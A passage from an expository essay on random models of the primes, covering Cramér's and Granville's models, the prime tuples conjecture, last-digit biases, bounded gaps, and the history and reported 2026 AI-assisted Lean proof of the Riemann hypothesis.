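| Actual count | 808,675,888,577,436 |

The corrected prediction is off by about 13 million, or one part in 60 million. A random set with this many pairs would typically miss its expected count by about 28 million, so chance alone could explain the error. The test is also sensitive to small errors in the constant, since changing it by one in the seventh decimal place would move the prediction by 61 million.

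The same method works for any pattern of k primes n + h₁, …, n + hₖ. For each prime p, let ν(p) be the number of different remainders that the shifts h₁, …, hₖ leave when divided by p. The correction for p is (1 − ν(p)/p) / (1 − 1/p)^k, and the product over all p is the constant for the pattern. If the shifts cover every remainder for some p, the constant is zero, as with n, n + 2 and n + 4, one of which is always a multiple of 3. Mathematicians call a pattern admissible if there is no such p. The prime tuples conjecture, or first Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, states that the number of times an admissible pattern occurs up to x is close to its constant times the integral of 1/(ln t)^k.

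The constants in the tuples conjecture vary from pattern to pattern. Pairs of primes that differ by 6 should be twice as common as twin primes, because n and n + 6 leave the same remainder on division by 3. However, Patrick Gallagher proved that the constants average 1 over all patterns of a given size. He also showed that if the tuples conjecture is true, gaps between primes near x, measured in units of ln x, follow the same exponential distribution as in Cramér's model. This is why such a crude model can describe typical gaps well.

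### Maier's theorem

Cramér's model also predicts the number of primes in short intervals. An interval of length (ln x)^λ near x should contain about (ln x)^(λ−1) members of the random set. If λ is greater than 2, this expected count is large enough that, with probability 1, the actual counts in all such intervals beyond some point are within 1% of it, or within any other positive percentage.

In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that primes in short intervals behave differently from a random set. As Freiberg (2026) states in *A tyro's approach to the tilted sieve*, for each λ above 1, the number of primes between x and x + (log x)^λ infinitely often exceeds the expected number by at least a fixed percentage, and infinitely often falls short by at least that percentage. The proof arranges numbers in a grid.

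1. Let P be the product of all primes up to z, which is roughly e^z. Row r of the grid consists of the numbers rP + 1, rP + 2, …, rP + y, where y = z^u for some fixed u.
2. Let r run from R to 2R, where R is a large fixed power of P. For the numbers x in the grid, ln x is then roughly a fixed multiple of z. So each row is an interval whose length is about (ln x)^u, up to a constant factor.
3. Column j contains the numbers rP + j. If j shares a prime factor with P, so does every number in the column, and the column contains no primes. For suitable z, theorems about primes in arithmetic progressions guarantee that all the other columns contain nearly equal numbers of primes.
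4. The total therefore depends on how many j up to y have no prime factor up to z. In a long stretch of whole numbers, the proportion is about e^(−γ)/ln z, where γ = 0.5772… is Euler's constant and e^(−γ) is 0.5615. But the first y numbers are not a typical stretch. If u = 2, then y = z², and any number up to z² without a prime factor up to z is either 1 or a prime. There are only about y/ln y of these, which is 0.5y/ln z.
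5. The grid thus contains 0.5/0.5615 = 0.89 times the expected number of primes, and at least one row must be 11% short or worse. If u is about 2.76, the same calculation gives an excess of 1%, so some row has at least 1% too many.

As u increases, the ratio keeps rising above 1 and falling below it, by smaller and smaller amounts. To get a result for any given λ, one chooses a larger u with an excess or a deficit, as required, and cuts the rows into pieces of the right length. At least one piece must deviate at least as much as the average does.

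Cramér's independence assumption fails here because every row has the same pattern of small divisors. This effect does not depend on chance and persists as the numbers grow. To capture it, the model has to include the divisors up to nearly ln x, a bound that rises with x. Correcting only the overall density of primes, or just removing the even numbers, would not be enough.

### The largest gaps again

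Andrew Granville applied the same idea to the largest gaps between primes. His model discards every number near x that has a prime factor up to a bound slightly smaller than ln x. It then includes each remaining number at random, with a probability raised to keep the overall density correct.

Intervals of length about (ln x)² that start at a multiple of P, the product of the discarded primes, contain only 0.89 times as many candidates as average intervals. A prime-free interval starting there can therefore be 1/0.89 times as long and still be equally likely. There are fewer of these starting points than in Cramér's calculation, but P is smaller than any fixed power of x, so this does not change the leading term. Granville's model thus predicts gaps of at least about 2e^(−γ)(ln x)², or 1.1229(ln x)², infinitely often.

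No known gap comes close to this, apart from those after the tiny primes 2, 3 and 7. The largest ratio in tables up to 10¹⁸ is 0.9206, for the gap of 1,132 mentioned above. These numbers are too small for Granville's effect to appear, so the tables are not good evidence for Cramér's constant of 1 or for a lower one. The product of the primes up to 43 is about 1.3 × 10¹⁶. Of the first 43² = 1,849 numbers after a multiple of it, 270 have no prime factor up to 43. An average stretch of that length has 262, so there is a slight surplus of possible primes at this size, not a shortage. Even for z = 1,000,000, where P has more than 400,000 digits, the shortage is only about 7%. Freiberg likewise says that finite data cannot decide between the two constants.

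Banks and colleagues proposed a model closer to how primes arise. The sieve of Eratosthenes finds the primes near n by removing the multiples of every prime up to √n, which are the numbers that leave remainder 0 when divided by that prime. The new model instead removes the numbers that leave a randomly chosen remainder for each prime. Stopping at √n would leave about 1.12 times too many numbers, so the sieve continues to about n^0.56, where the density of the remaining numbers matches that of the primes.

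With probability 1, the surviving set satisfies the tuples conjecture for a wide range of patterns, with errors not much larger than √x in the best case. Granville's set satisfies it only with much larger errors. The largest gaps in the new model are at least about 1.1229(ln x)², but the proved upper bound includes an extra factor that grows extremely slowly. Removing that factor would require knowing the fewest numbers a sieve can leave in an interval, which is an unsolved problem. If the usual guess about that problem is right, the largest gaps are about 1.1229(ln x)².

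They also proved that any set of whole numbers, random or not, has gaps of at least a constant times (ln x)²/ln ln x if it satisfies a sufficiently strong and uniform version of the tuples conjecture. Most of the size of the predicted gaps therefore follows from the tuples conjecture alone.

### Two conjectures that cannot both be true

In their second conjecture, from 1923, Hardy and Littlewood proposed that for y ≥ 2, no run of y consecutive whole numbers starting at 3 or later contains more primes than the numbers from 1 to y. In symbols, π(x + y) ≤ π(x) + π(y) for all whole numbers x, y ≥ 2, where π(x) is the number of primes up to x. The conjecture is plausible because primes become rarer as numbers grow, and no computation has found an exception.

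In 1973 Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved that the tuples conjecture contradicts the second Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, which states that π(x + y) ≤ π(x) + π(y) for all integers x, y ≥ 2. They showed that some admissible pattern fits into an interval of length y but has more than π(y) members. The tuples conjecture implies that every admissible pattern occurs among the primes infinitely often, so one such pattern would produce infinitely many exceptions to the inequality.

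To find an admissible set with more than π(y) members in a window of length y, Hensley and Richards centred the window on 0 and used the primes up to y/2 together with their negatives. Primes are denser among smaller numbers, so this set has more members than there are primes up to y. For y = 20,000, it has 2 × 1,229 = 2,458 members, while π(20,000) is 2,262. The set is not yet admissible, because with the smallest primes and their negatives included, it covers every remainder modulo some primes. Hensley and Richards showed that for large y, dropping enough small primes makes the set admissible and still leaves more than π(y) members.

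Later computer searches found an admissible pattern of 447 numbers in a window of 3,159, and π(3,159) is 446. The tuples conjecture predicts that this pattern first occurs among the primes somewhere between about 10¹⁷⁴ and 10¹¹⁹⁸. Nobody has found an occurrence, so either conjecture could still be the false one.

Most number theorists doubt the second conjecture. The tuples conjecture comes from an explicit calculation, and its predictions match counts to many digits. The second conjecture is an extrapolation from small numbers, where it would hold whichever of the two was right, so the lack of known counterexamples is almost no evidence for it. Primes do become rarer in typical intervals, but the conjecture is about the intervals with the most primes.

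### The last digits of consecutive primes

Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and in the long run each ending is equally common. If the last digits of consecutive primes were independent, the 16 possible pairs of endings would be equally common too. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan (2016), in *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes*, counted these pairs for the first hundred million primes, where independence would give about 6.25 million of each. The counts below are in millions.

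| Prime ends in | Next ends in 1 | Next ends in 3 | Next ends in 7 | Next ends in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 7.43 | 7.50 | 5.44 |
| 3 | 6.01 | 4.44 | 7.04 | 7.50 |
| 7 | 6.37 | 6.76 | 4.44 | 7.43 |
| 9 | 7.99 | 6.37 | 6.01 | 4.62 |

Consecutive primes end in the same digit 18% of the time instead of 25%. This is partly because, after a prime ending in 1, numbers ending in 3, 7 and 9 all come up before the next number ending in 1. But Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan point out that gaps shorter than 10 are too rare to account for a bias of the size they predict for large x.

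Their own explanation uses the tuples conjecture. They estimated how often n and n + h are both prime with no primes in between, then added up the results for all h that lead to a given pair of endings. For two primes at distance h, the tuples constant averages slightly less than 1 over short ranges of h. The part of this shortfall that grows with the range falls entirely on multiples of 10, which are the distances at which the last digit repeats. For each repeated ending, their formula multiplies the expected sixteenth by approximately

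1 − 1.5 × (ln ln x)/(ln x) − 0.34/ln x.

Up to the hundred-millionth prime, a little above 2 billion, the formula gives 4.81 million for each repeated ending. The actual counts are 4.44 to 4.62 million, so the formula accounts for most of the difference from 6.25 million. For two different endings, both orders can be added together, such as 1 followed by 9 and 9 followed by 1. The formula then gives 13.46 million for each of the six combinations, and the counts range from 13.43 to 13.88 million. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan expect smaller terms omitted from the formula to account for some of the remaining error.

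Other people had already noticed the bias in tables, so the formula did not forecast it. But the formula has no adjustable constants to fit to the data, and it follows from a conjecture made more than 90 years earlier for a different purpose. The bias should disappear very slowly. By the same formula, repeated last digits are still almost 4% too rare at 10¹⁰⁰.

### Polynomials in place of whole numbers

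Number theorists can also test these heuristics on polynomials with coefficients in a finite field. A finite field is a finite number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as the remainders on division by a prime. Irreducible polynomials, which do not factor into polynomials of lower degree, play the role of primes. In a field with q elements, about 1/n of the polynomials of degree n with leading coefficient 1 are irreducible, just as about 1/ln x of the integers near x are prime.

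Will Sawin and Mark Shusterman proved the analogue of the twin prime conjecture for polynomials over certain finite fields, in work first posted in 2018. For any fixed nonzero polynomial h, they showed that f and f + h are both irreducible about as often as the random model predicts, including the constant in the analogue of Hardy and Littlewood's formula. Their theorem requires the number of elements in the field, q, to be a power of an odd prime p and larger than 685,090p². For p = 3, the smallest such field has 3¹⁵ elements, or about 14 million.

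A related prediction about polynomials fails. Brian Conrad, Keith Conrad and Robert Gross (2008) studied how often a formula such as g⁸ + t³ gives an irreducible polynomial when g is replaced by different polynomials in t. When the coefficients come from the field with two elements, 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0, the usual heuristic predicts infinitely many irreducible values, because the formula itself does not factor and no irreducible polynomial divides all its values. Richard Swan's work from 1962 implies that there are none.

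In this field, the derivative of g⁸ is 8g⁷g′ = 0, so g⁸ + t³ has the derivative t² whatever g is. The derivative helps determine whether a polynomial without repeated factors has an even or odd number of irreducible factors. For g⁸ + t³ this number is always even, so it cannot be 1. Checking small divisors does not reveal this pattern. Conrad, Conrad and Gross added a correction based on how often the number of factors is even or odd, and the corrected predictions fit their counts.

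Sawin and Shusterman used the same property of derivatives to prove their theorem. It let them control the parity of the number of factors, which existing methods for ordinary primes cannot do. Whole numbers have no useful equivalent of the derivative, so neither the counterexample nor the proof carries over directly.

### What mathematicians have proved about gaps

The twin prime conjecture is still open in December 2026. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by at most 70,000,000, the first finite bound. James Maynard lowered the bound to 600, and the collaborative Polymath project lowered it to 246, where it stayed for about twelve years. MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* lists five papers with smaller bounds, dated between 30 August and 3 September 2026.

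In *Bounded gaps between primes* (2026), Stadlmann proved a bound of 240, which she describes as the smallest possible improvement and a proof of concept. OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes* gives a proof by the company's model GPT-6 Astra of a bound of 186. Romyar Sharifi then prompted the same model to produce *Prime gaps at most 182* (4 September 2026).

These theorems are still far from the tuples conjecture. OpenAI proves that for every admissible pattern of 40 numbers, infinitely many shifted copies contain at least two primes. One such pattern has a width of 186, so infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186. Under the tuples conjecture, all 40 numbers are prime in infinitely many copies. Lewulis (2026), in *Clusters of primes revisited*, proves that three primes occur infinitely often within a distance of 31,140, whereas the conjectured distance is 6. The paper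 also mentions a newer preprint that lowers the bound to 20,370.

Current methods can't lower the bound to 2. Sieves have great difficulty telling numbers with an odd number of prime factors from those with an even number, and this parity barrier prevents them from isolating pairs of primes. Even under a strong unproved assumption about how evenly primes spread over remainders, the Polymath project's bound is 6. Su Weijie, the OpenAI researcher who worked with the model on the bound of 186, said in an interview that more refined numerical optimisation could not be expected to overcome the barrier (韩, 2026, *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*).

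For large gaps, too, the proved bounds are far from the predictions. OpenAI's *Improved long gaps between primes*, another proof by GPT-6 Astra, shows that the largest gap up to x is at least a constant times

ln x × (ln ln x)² × (ln ln ln ln x) / (ln ln ln x)².

This improves a bound that Robert Rankin proved in 1938 by a factor of ln ln x, but it is still much smaller than (ln x)² for large x.

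In the other direction, Cramér had shown that the Riemann hypothesis limits gaps between primes up to x to a constant times √x × ln x. This limit now holds unconditionally because the hypothesis has been proved, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reported in November. At x = 10¹⁸, √x × ln x is about 41 billion, while (ln x)² is about 1,718.

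## The Riemann hypothesis before and after its proof

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859, and it was proved in November 2026. In the intervening 167 years, mathematicians produced a random model for it, checked trillions of cases, published reasons to doubt it and made at least one bet. We can now compare all of these with the answer.

### The zeta function and the Möbius function

For s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

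ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Euler showed that the zeta function also equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p, because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers s = σ + it, where σ is the real part and t is the height. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points with real parts between 0 and 1. The lowest of these above the real axis is ½ + 14.1347i. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of this second kind have real part exactly ½, which puts them on a single vertical line, the critical line. Any such zero with real part β has a partner at the same height with real part 1 − β.

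Each zero adds a wave to the error in the usual estimate for the number of primes up to x. If the zero has real part β, its wave grows roughly like x^β. A single zero to the right of the critical line would therefore eventually make the error much larger than √x, the size that Cramér's random set suggests.

An equivalent form of the hypothesis uses the Möbius function μ(n), which is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. So μ(6) = 1, μ(7) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. M(x) is the sum of μ(n) for all n up to x. For example, M(10) = −1.

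Turning Euler's product upside down gives

1/ζ(s) = μ(1) + μ(2)/2ˢ + μ(3)/3ˢ + …

If |M(x)| eventually stays below x^θ, this sum converges whenever the real part of s is greater than θ. At a zero of ζ, however, 1/ζ(s) is infinite, so ζ can have no zeros in that region. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that |M(x)| eventually stays below x^θ for every θ greater than ½. Loosely, M(x) grows no faster than about √x. (Franz Mertens's stronger claim, that |M(x)| is below √x for every x greater than 1, turned out to be false.)

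### Denjoy's coin tosses

In 1931 the French mathematician Arnaud Denjoy pointed out that a sum of coin tosses behaves this way. After N fair tosses, the difference between heads and tails is typically about √N, and with probability 1 it eventually stays below N^θ for any θ above ½. About 61% of whole numbers (6/π²) have a nonzero μ. If fair coin tosses decided the sign of each nonzero μ, M(x) would have a standard deviation of about 0.78√x, and the Riemann hypothesis would hold with probability 1.

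J. E. Littlewood, a leading number theorist, wrote in 1962 that he believed the hypothesis to be false and could imagine no reason why it should be true. The statistician I. J. Good had edited the book in which this appeared. In 1968 he and R. F. Churchhouse suggested a reason by testing whether the values of the Möbius function behave like Denjoy's coin tosses.

Good and Churchhouse computed the Möbius function μ(n) for n up to 33 million and added up its values in blocks of 1,000. A model that treats these values as random predicts that the block sums follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 24.7, and the computed sums fitted it well. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a bound on M(x), the sum of μ(n) for n up to x, and in the random model this bound holds with probability 1. But that probability assumes the model is right, so credence in the hypothesis also has to allow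 for the model being wrong.

One of their counts shows that the model of independent draws is wrong in some respects. They found 12,938,407 zeros among the 33 million values, and the expected number was 12,938,405.6. Independent draws would typically miss that number by about 2,800, so the agreement is far too close for chance. It is this close because the zeros fall at multiples of 4, 9, 25 and the other squares of primes, and the multiples of each square occur at regular intervals.

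The signs are not independent either. For odd n, μ(2n) = −μ(n), and in general μ(mn) = μ(m)μ(n) when m and n share no prime factor. In 1944 Aurel Wintner accounted for this by tossing a coin for each prime and multiplying to get the other signs. The sum still stays below x^θ with probability 1 for every θ above ½.

Later computations took M(x) much further:

| x | M(x) | M(x)/√x |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 212 | 0.21 |
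| 10⁸ | 1,928 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁰ | −33,722 | −0.34 |
| 10¹² | 62,366 | 0.06 |
| 10¹⁴ | −875,575 | −0.09 |
| 10¹⁶ | −3,195,437 | −0.03 |

If the ratios had a standard deviation of 0.78, six this small would occur only about once in 700 tries. This discrepancy is real, unlike the suspiciously even digits of e. M(x) is a sum of waves, one for each pair of zeros, and if all the zeros lie on the critical line, its typical size is only about 0.17√x. So the coin model considerably overestimates the size of M(x), but this is not evidence against the hypothesis.

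The more serious weakness is that Denjoy's argument assumes what it is meant to support. A zero off the critical line would be a hidden structure in the signs of μ, and an argument that treats those signs as unrelated cannot detect it. The 1968 test could not have detected such a zero either. A zero with real part 0.9 at height 10¹² would have changed M(33,000,000) by far less than 1.

The same reasoning fails in some other number systems. In 2006 Harold Diamond, Hugh Montgomery and Ulrike Vorhauer showed that real numbers can be chosen to serve as primes so that their products are spread quite evenly, but the resulting zeta function has zeros far to the right of ½. A coin-toss model of that system would wrongly predict a sum of about √x. The comparison is imperfect because the whole numbers are more evenly spread than those products, but it shows that Denjoy's argument needs some further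 fact about whole numbers.

### Checking zeros, and a bet

The other way to test the hypothesis was to compute the zeros. David Farmer explains the standard method, due to Alan Turing, in a survey of the published doubts (Farmer (2022), *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis*). The function Z(t) takes real values and is zero exactly where ζ(½ + it) is zero, so each change of sign reveals a zero on the critical line. A separate formula gives the total number of zeros up to a given height, whether or not they are on the line. If the number of sign changes up to that height equals this total, every zero up to that height is on the line.

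Turing hoped the Riemann hypothesis would turn out to be false. In 1950 he computed zeros of the zeta function on an early computer in Manchester, and he later wrote that he was trying more to find one off the critical line than to show there were none. The first 1,104 zeros were all on the line.

By the early 1970s the count of zeros known to be on the critical line had reached 3.5 million, but Don Zagier still thought the hypothesis was false. He bet two bottles of good Bordeaux against Enrico Bombieri, who firmly believed it. Since neither man wanted to wait for a proof, they agreed that Bombieri would also win if the first 300 million zeros were on the line. Marcus du Sautoy tells the story in *The Music of the Primes* (2003).

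Zagier chose 300 million zeros because of an auxiliary graph that would cross a certain line only if the hypothesis failed. The graph stays well away from that line for the first few million zeros, so it would not cross there even if the hypothesis were false. Zagier estimated that by 300 million zeros it would have come close often enough to cross, unless something was preventing it.

By Bayes's formula, a hypothesis gains hardly any support from passing a test that it would almost certainly have passed even if false. So Zagier could consistently dismiss the check of the first 3.5 million zeros as evidence and accept a check of 300 million as a fair test.

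A group in Amsterdam that included Jan van de Lune and Herman te Riele checked the first 200 million zeros and planned to stop there. Hendrik Lenstra told them about Zagier's bet, and they continued past 300 million. Every zero they checked was on the critical line. Zagier paid for the wine and came to believe the hypothesis.

It is less clear that 300 million was enough. Andrew Odlyzko, who computed zeros at far greater heights, warned that the zeta function's true behavior appears only very high up. Farmer reports Odlyzko's view that we would have to reach regions where S(t), the difference between the actual number of zeros up to height t and a smooth estimate of it, is routinely above 100. The largest value in the computations Farmer describes is 3.345. By a theorem of Atle Selberg, typical values of S(t) reach 100 only at heights so large that the number of digits in t is itself a number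 with more than 85,000 digits. Zagier's estimate was good for the kind of failure he had in mind, but other kinds could have first appeared at much greater heights.

By 2021, computation had verified the hypothesis for 12,363,153,437,138 zeros. In *Reflections on the Millennium Problems*, Trefethen (2026) asked in August whether this made it 99.9999999999% proved, and answered "Of course not." The computation did, however, limit the effect a counterexample could have on the prime count. Trefethen roughly estimated that a zero beyond the first 10¹³ with real part β would guarantee an error of only about 10⁻¹³ × x^β/ln x. If β were 0.6, the error at x = 10³⁰ would be about 1,400 primes, while ordinary fluctuations there are on the scale of √x/ln x, or about 14 trillion. The two would become comparable only near x = 10¹³⁰.

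### The published doubts

Like Littlewood, Paul Turán thought the Riemann hypothesis was false, according to folklore that Ivić reports in *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis*. That paper, first presented in 1996, is the most detailed case against the hypothesis. Farmer set out to answer all its arguments, but said he was not trying to persuade anyone that the hypothesis was true.

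One of Ivić's arguments concerns near misses, noticed by D. H. Lehmer in the 1950s, in which Z(t) barely crosses zero before turning back. If it ever turned back without reaching zero, at any t above about 1,000, the hypothesis would be false. Near the 6,709th and 6,710th zeros, lowering the graph by 0.004 would remove both crossings. Farmer replies that close pairs are normal. The zeros come about as close together as a standard random model predicts, and all the zeros in that model satisfy the analogue of the hypothesis.

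Farmer accepts that the hypothesis is, in his words, "barely true". The de Bruijn–Newman constant is at most 0 if and only if the hypothesis holds, and Brad Rodgers and Terence Tao proved that it is at least 0. The hypothesis therefore requires the constant to be exactly 0, with no margin. Farmer does not regard this as evidence for or against the hypothesis.

Ivić also pointed to a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn constructed in 1936. It has the same kind of symmetry as ζ and infinitely many zeros on the critical line, but also infinitely many off it, including one at about 0.81 + 85.7i. As Ivić acknowledged, the function has no product over primes like Euler's, which probably explains the difference. He worried, however, that the influence of Euler's product might not reach as far as the critical line. The example rules out any proof that uses only the symmetry. It is weaker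 evidence that ζ itself has zeros off the line, particularly since this function has one at a height of only 86.

Ivić's other arguments extrapolate from known facts about the size of ζ. Mathematicians conjecture that the error terms for the averages of |ζ|² and |ζ|⁴ on the critical line have exponents ¼ and ½. If the exponent for the 2k-th power were always k/4, the Riemann hypothesis would be false. Farmer objects that two data points are a poor basis for a rule with no principle behind it. Ivić also found it "hardly conceivable" that the graph of Z(t) would consist of ever more tightly packed spikes. Farmer agrees that this is hard to believe, but mathematicians had already proved that a substantial share of the zeros lie on the line, so those spikes must exist whether or not the hypothesis is true.

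Blanc (2017), in *A new reason for doubting the Riemann hypothesis*, expected counterexamples near unusually high peaks of |ζ|. His argument uses an identity with one side that seems likely to be large near such a peak and another that has to be small. Farmer worked out the terms for a simpler model and found that the large quantities were multiplied by tiny factors, so the identity need not lead to a contradiction. He thought that a contradiction, if there were one, would more likely show that gaps between zeros cannot be so wide than that a zero is off the critical line.

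The idea that counterexamples are more likely near peaks also affects how strongly computations support the hypothesis. According to Gowers, Bombieri gave extra weight to 175 million zeros that Odlyzko had checked at a great height, because counterexamples seemed more likely there. Farmer, however, considers it a mistake to believe that counterexamples are more likely near the unusually large gaps between zeros that cause the peaks seen in computations. If he is right, Odlyzko's search was a valuable extra sample but not an especially severe test.

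### What random matrices added

The random model in Farmer's replies comes from matrices. In the early 1970s Hugh Montgomery found a formula for how the zeros should be spaced, and the physicist Freeman Dyson recognised it from the study of random matrices. The eigenvalues of a unitary matrix are numbers that all lie on a circle. In a large random unitary matrix, the gaps between them follow a definite pattern, which the gaps between the zeros Odlyzko computed closely matched.

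This agreement could not directly test the Riemann hypothesis, because its equivalent in the matrix model, that the eigenvalues lie on the circle, is true by definition. Statistics from trillions of zeros would also look the same if a single pair much higher up were off the line.

The connection with random matrices removed a class of objections to the hypothesis, since a feature that also appears in random unitary matrices, such as Lehmer's close pairs, cannot be a sign that the hypothesis fails. It also led to precise predictions that nobody would have guessed, and their success suggested that there was an undiscovered reason for the connection. One old idea is that the zeros are the eigenvalues of some natural object that would force them onto the critical line, as a unitary matrix forces its eigenvalues onto a circle. Gowers reports that Peter Sarnak gave the connection as one of his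 reasons for believing the hypothesis. But it was a poor guide to when a proof would come. In a later foreword, Ivić recalls being told that random matrix methods were already proving the hypothesis, and writes that almost ten years after these methods had arrived, a proof seemed as distant as ever.

### The proof

Until October 2026 nobody could exclude zeros from any vertical strip next to the line σ = 1, however thin. That month OpenAI released a 199-page paper, written by one of its models, proving that no zero has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that this limits the error in the prime count to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁸ that is more than 100,000 times the limit from the Riemann hypothesis. They quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called the theorem an intermediate result that nobody had imagined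 proving without also proving the full hypothesis.

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are sums like ζ(s) with a repeating pattern of coefficients. These functions control how primes are distributed among the possible remainders on division by a fixed number, so the proof proves the assumption behind Boklan and Conway's estimate for Fermat primes.

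Alpöge published no paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

1. The formal statement means what it should. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
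2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem at the end is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The logic is valid. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted an exported copy of the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is consistent.

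The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks on all 175,187 files and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed. Alessandro Masullo's human-written manuscript, which became public on the same day as Alpöge's proof, has not reached that stage. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo says the 940 pages are far from ready.

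The only complete argument so far is in Lean, and people have only begun to understand it. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it leaves unproved. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but does not derive one essential bound.

### Which grounds for belief held up

The hypothesis is true, but people believed it for many different reasons, and one outcome cannot confirm all of them. The method of proof helps somewhat to tell them apart.

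Of the reasons for believing the Riemann hypothesis before it was proved, the analogy with polynomials over finite fields did best, since it supplied both the correct answer and a route to the proof. Each such setting has its own zeta functions, and André Weil and Pierre Deligne had proved the corresponding hypotheses in the 20th century. Bombieri thought these results too compelling to dismiss. Gowers described how one might use them, by taking a known proof and asking what would play the part of each ingredient for the ordinary zeta function. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes a very similar approach. He calls the argument a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's method for finite fields, and much of the work went into finding a substitute for one ingredient that whole numbers seem to lack.

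Gowers also mentioned the hope of proving the hypothesis for a whole class of functions at once, and the proof does cover all Dirichlet L-functions. Farmer predicted in 2022 that the deep facts in any proof would come from number theory and not from analysis, because he thought analytic methods tend to give results with some margin and the hypothesis leaves none. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) summarises the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

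Denjoy's argument is harder to credit. It predicted the right growth rate for M(x), but it treated the signs as unrelated only because no one knew of a reason for them to be related. Neither Alpöge's announcement nor Holtz's summary relies on a coin-toss model. The random-matrix comparison is also harder to credit, because the hypothesis puts the zeros on the line without determining their spacing. The proof therefore does not explain why the spacing matches that of random-matrix eigenvalues. A shorter proof that people can follow may yet connect the hypothesis to these heuristics.

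Gowers mentions another informal argument, which he came to appreciate after his colleague Aled Walker explained it. Mathematicians had proved that at least 40% of the zeros lie on the critical line. A natural set of zeros might lie entirely on the line or be scattered around it, but a set mostly on the line with some exceptions would be strange. This is the no-miracle principle again, and here its conclusion was correct. But the doubters had relied on similar intuitions. Ivić, for example, found the packed spikes hardly conceivable.

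### Right about the truth, wrong about the date

Most mathematicians expected the hypothesis to be true, but opinion was less unanimous than it may now seem. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, remembers it as something "everyone believed was true". But three years earlier, Gowers had said that expert opinion varied, that most experts thought the hypothesis was probably true but might be false, and that Odlyzko was completely agnostic. Gowers himself put the probability that it was true at 90% or more.

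Forecasts of the date were much worse. A week before the announcement, the forecast on the site Metaculus was about 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters there do not update their numbers, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still far from 2026. According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Terence Tao said on a podcast in October, five weeks before the proof, that the problem needed something beyond current AI, and predicted that humans and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

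Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%, and said that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. Someone who knew only that the problem had gone unsolved for 167 years might put the chance of a proof in the next year at 1 in 168, or about 0.07% for 40 days. Claude's estimate was slightly lower, even though AI systems were solving famous problems every month. Mowshowitz adds that Claude's largest error was failing to treat the question as a hint that somebody might already have a proof.

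A vaguer forecast did better. In August, Trefethen, who became a professor in the 1980s, wrote that he expected at least one of three famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, to be solved in his lifetime.

Forecasts of whether the hypothesis was true and forecasts of when it would be proved draw on different evidence. Trillions of zeros on the critical line, or a close match with random matrices, can make the hypothesis more credible without bringing a proof any nearer. The date of the proof depended on how quickly the methods and the people or machines using them were improving. The clearest public sign of that improvement was the zero-free strip, which appeared only 45 days before the proof.

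## Three number patterns that held for a very long time and then failed

Computers have tested the Riemann hypothesis on trillions of zeros and found every one on the critical line. Three related claims also held in every case checked but turned out to be false.

The first claim is that π(x), the number of primes up to x, is always less than the estimate li(x). George Pólya conjectured that L(x) is never positive for x ≥ 2, where L(x) is the number of whole numbers up to x with an even number of prime factors, counting repeated factors, minus the number with an odd number. The Mertens conjecture is that M(x), the running total of the Möbius function up to x, always lies between −√x and √x.

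| Claim | Early numerical support | Disproof | First exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| π(x) < li(x) | up to 3,000,000 | Littlewood, 1914 | between 10¹⁹ and 1.4 × 10³¹⁶ |
| L(x) ≤ 0 | up to 1,500 | Haselgrove, 1958 | 906,150,257 |
| M(x) between −√x and √x | up to 10,000 | Odlyzko and te Riele, 1985 | between 10¹⁶ and about e^(1.96 × 10¹⁹) |

### The primes and li(x)

The function li(x), the integral of 1/ln t up to x, estimates the number of primes up to x by adding up the density given by the prime number theorem. The estimate is excellent but always seems slightly too high. Granville and Martin's *Prime Number Races* gives an excess of about 750 at x = 10⁸ and about 1.9 billion at 10²². According to *New bounds for the prime counting function π(x)* (2014), Gauss checked the pattern up to 3,000,000 and conjectured that it always holds.

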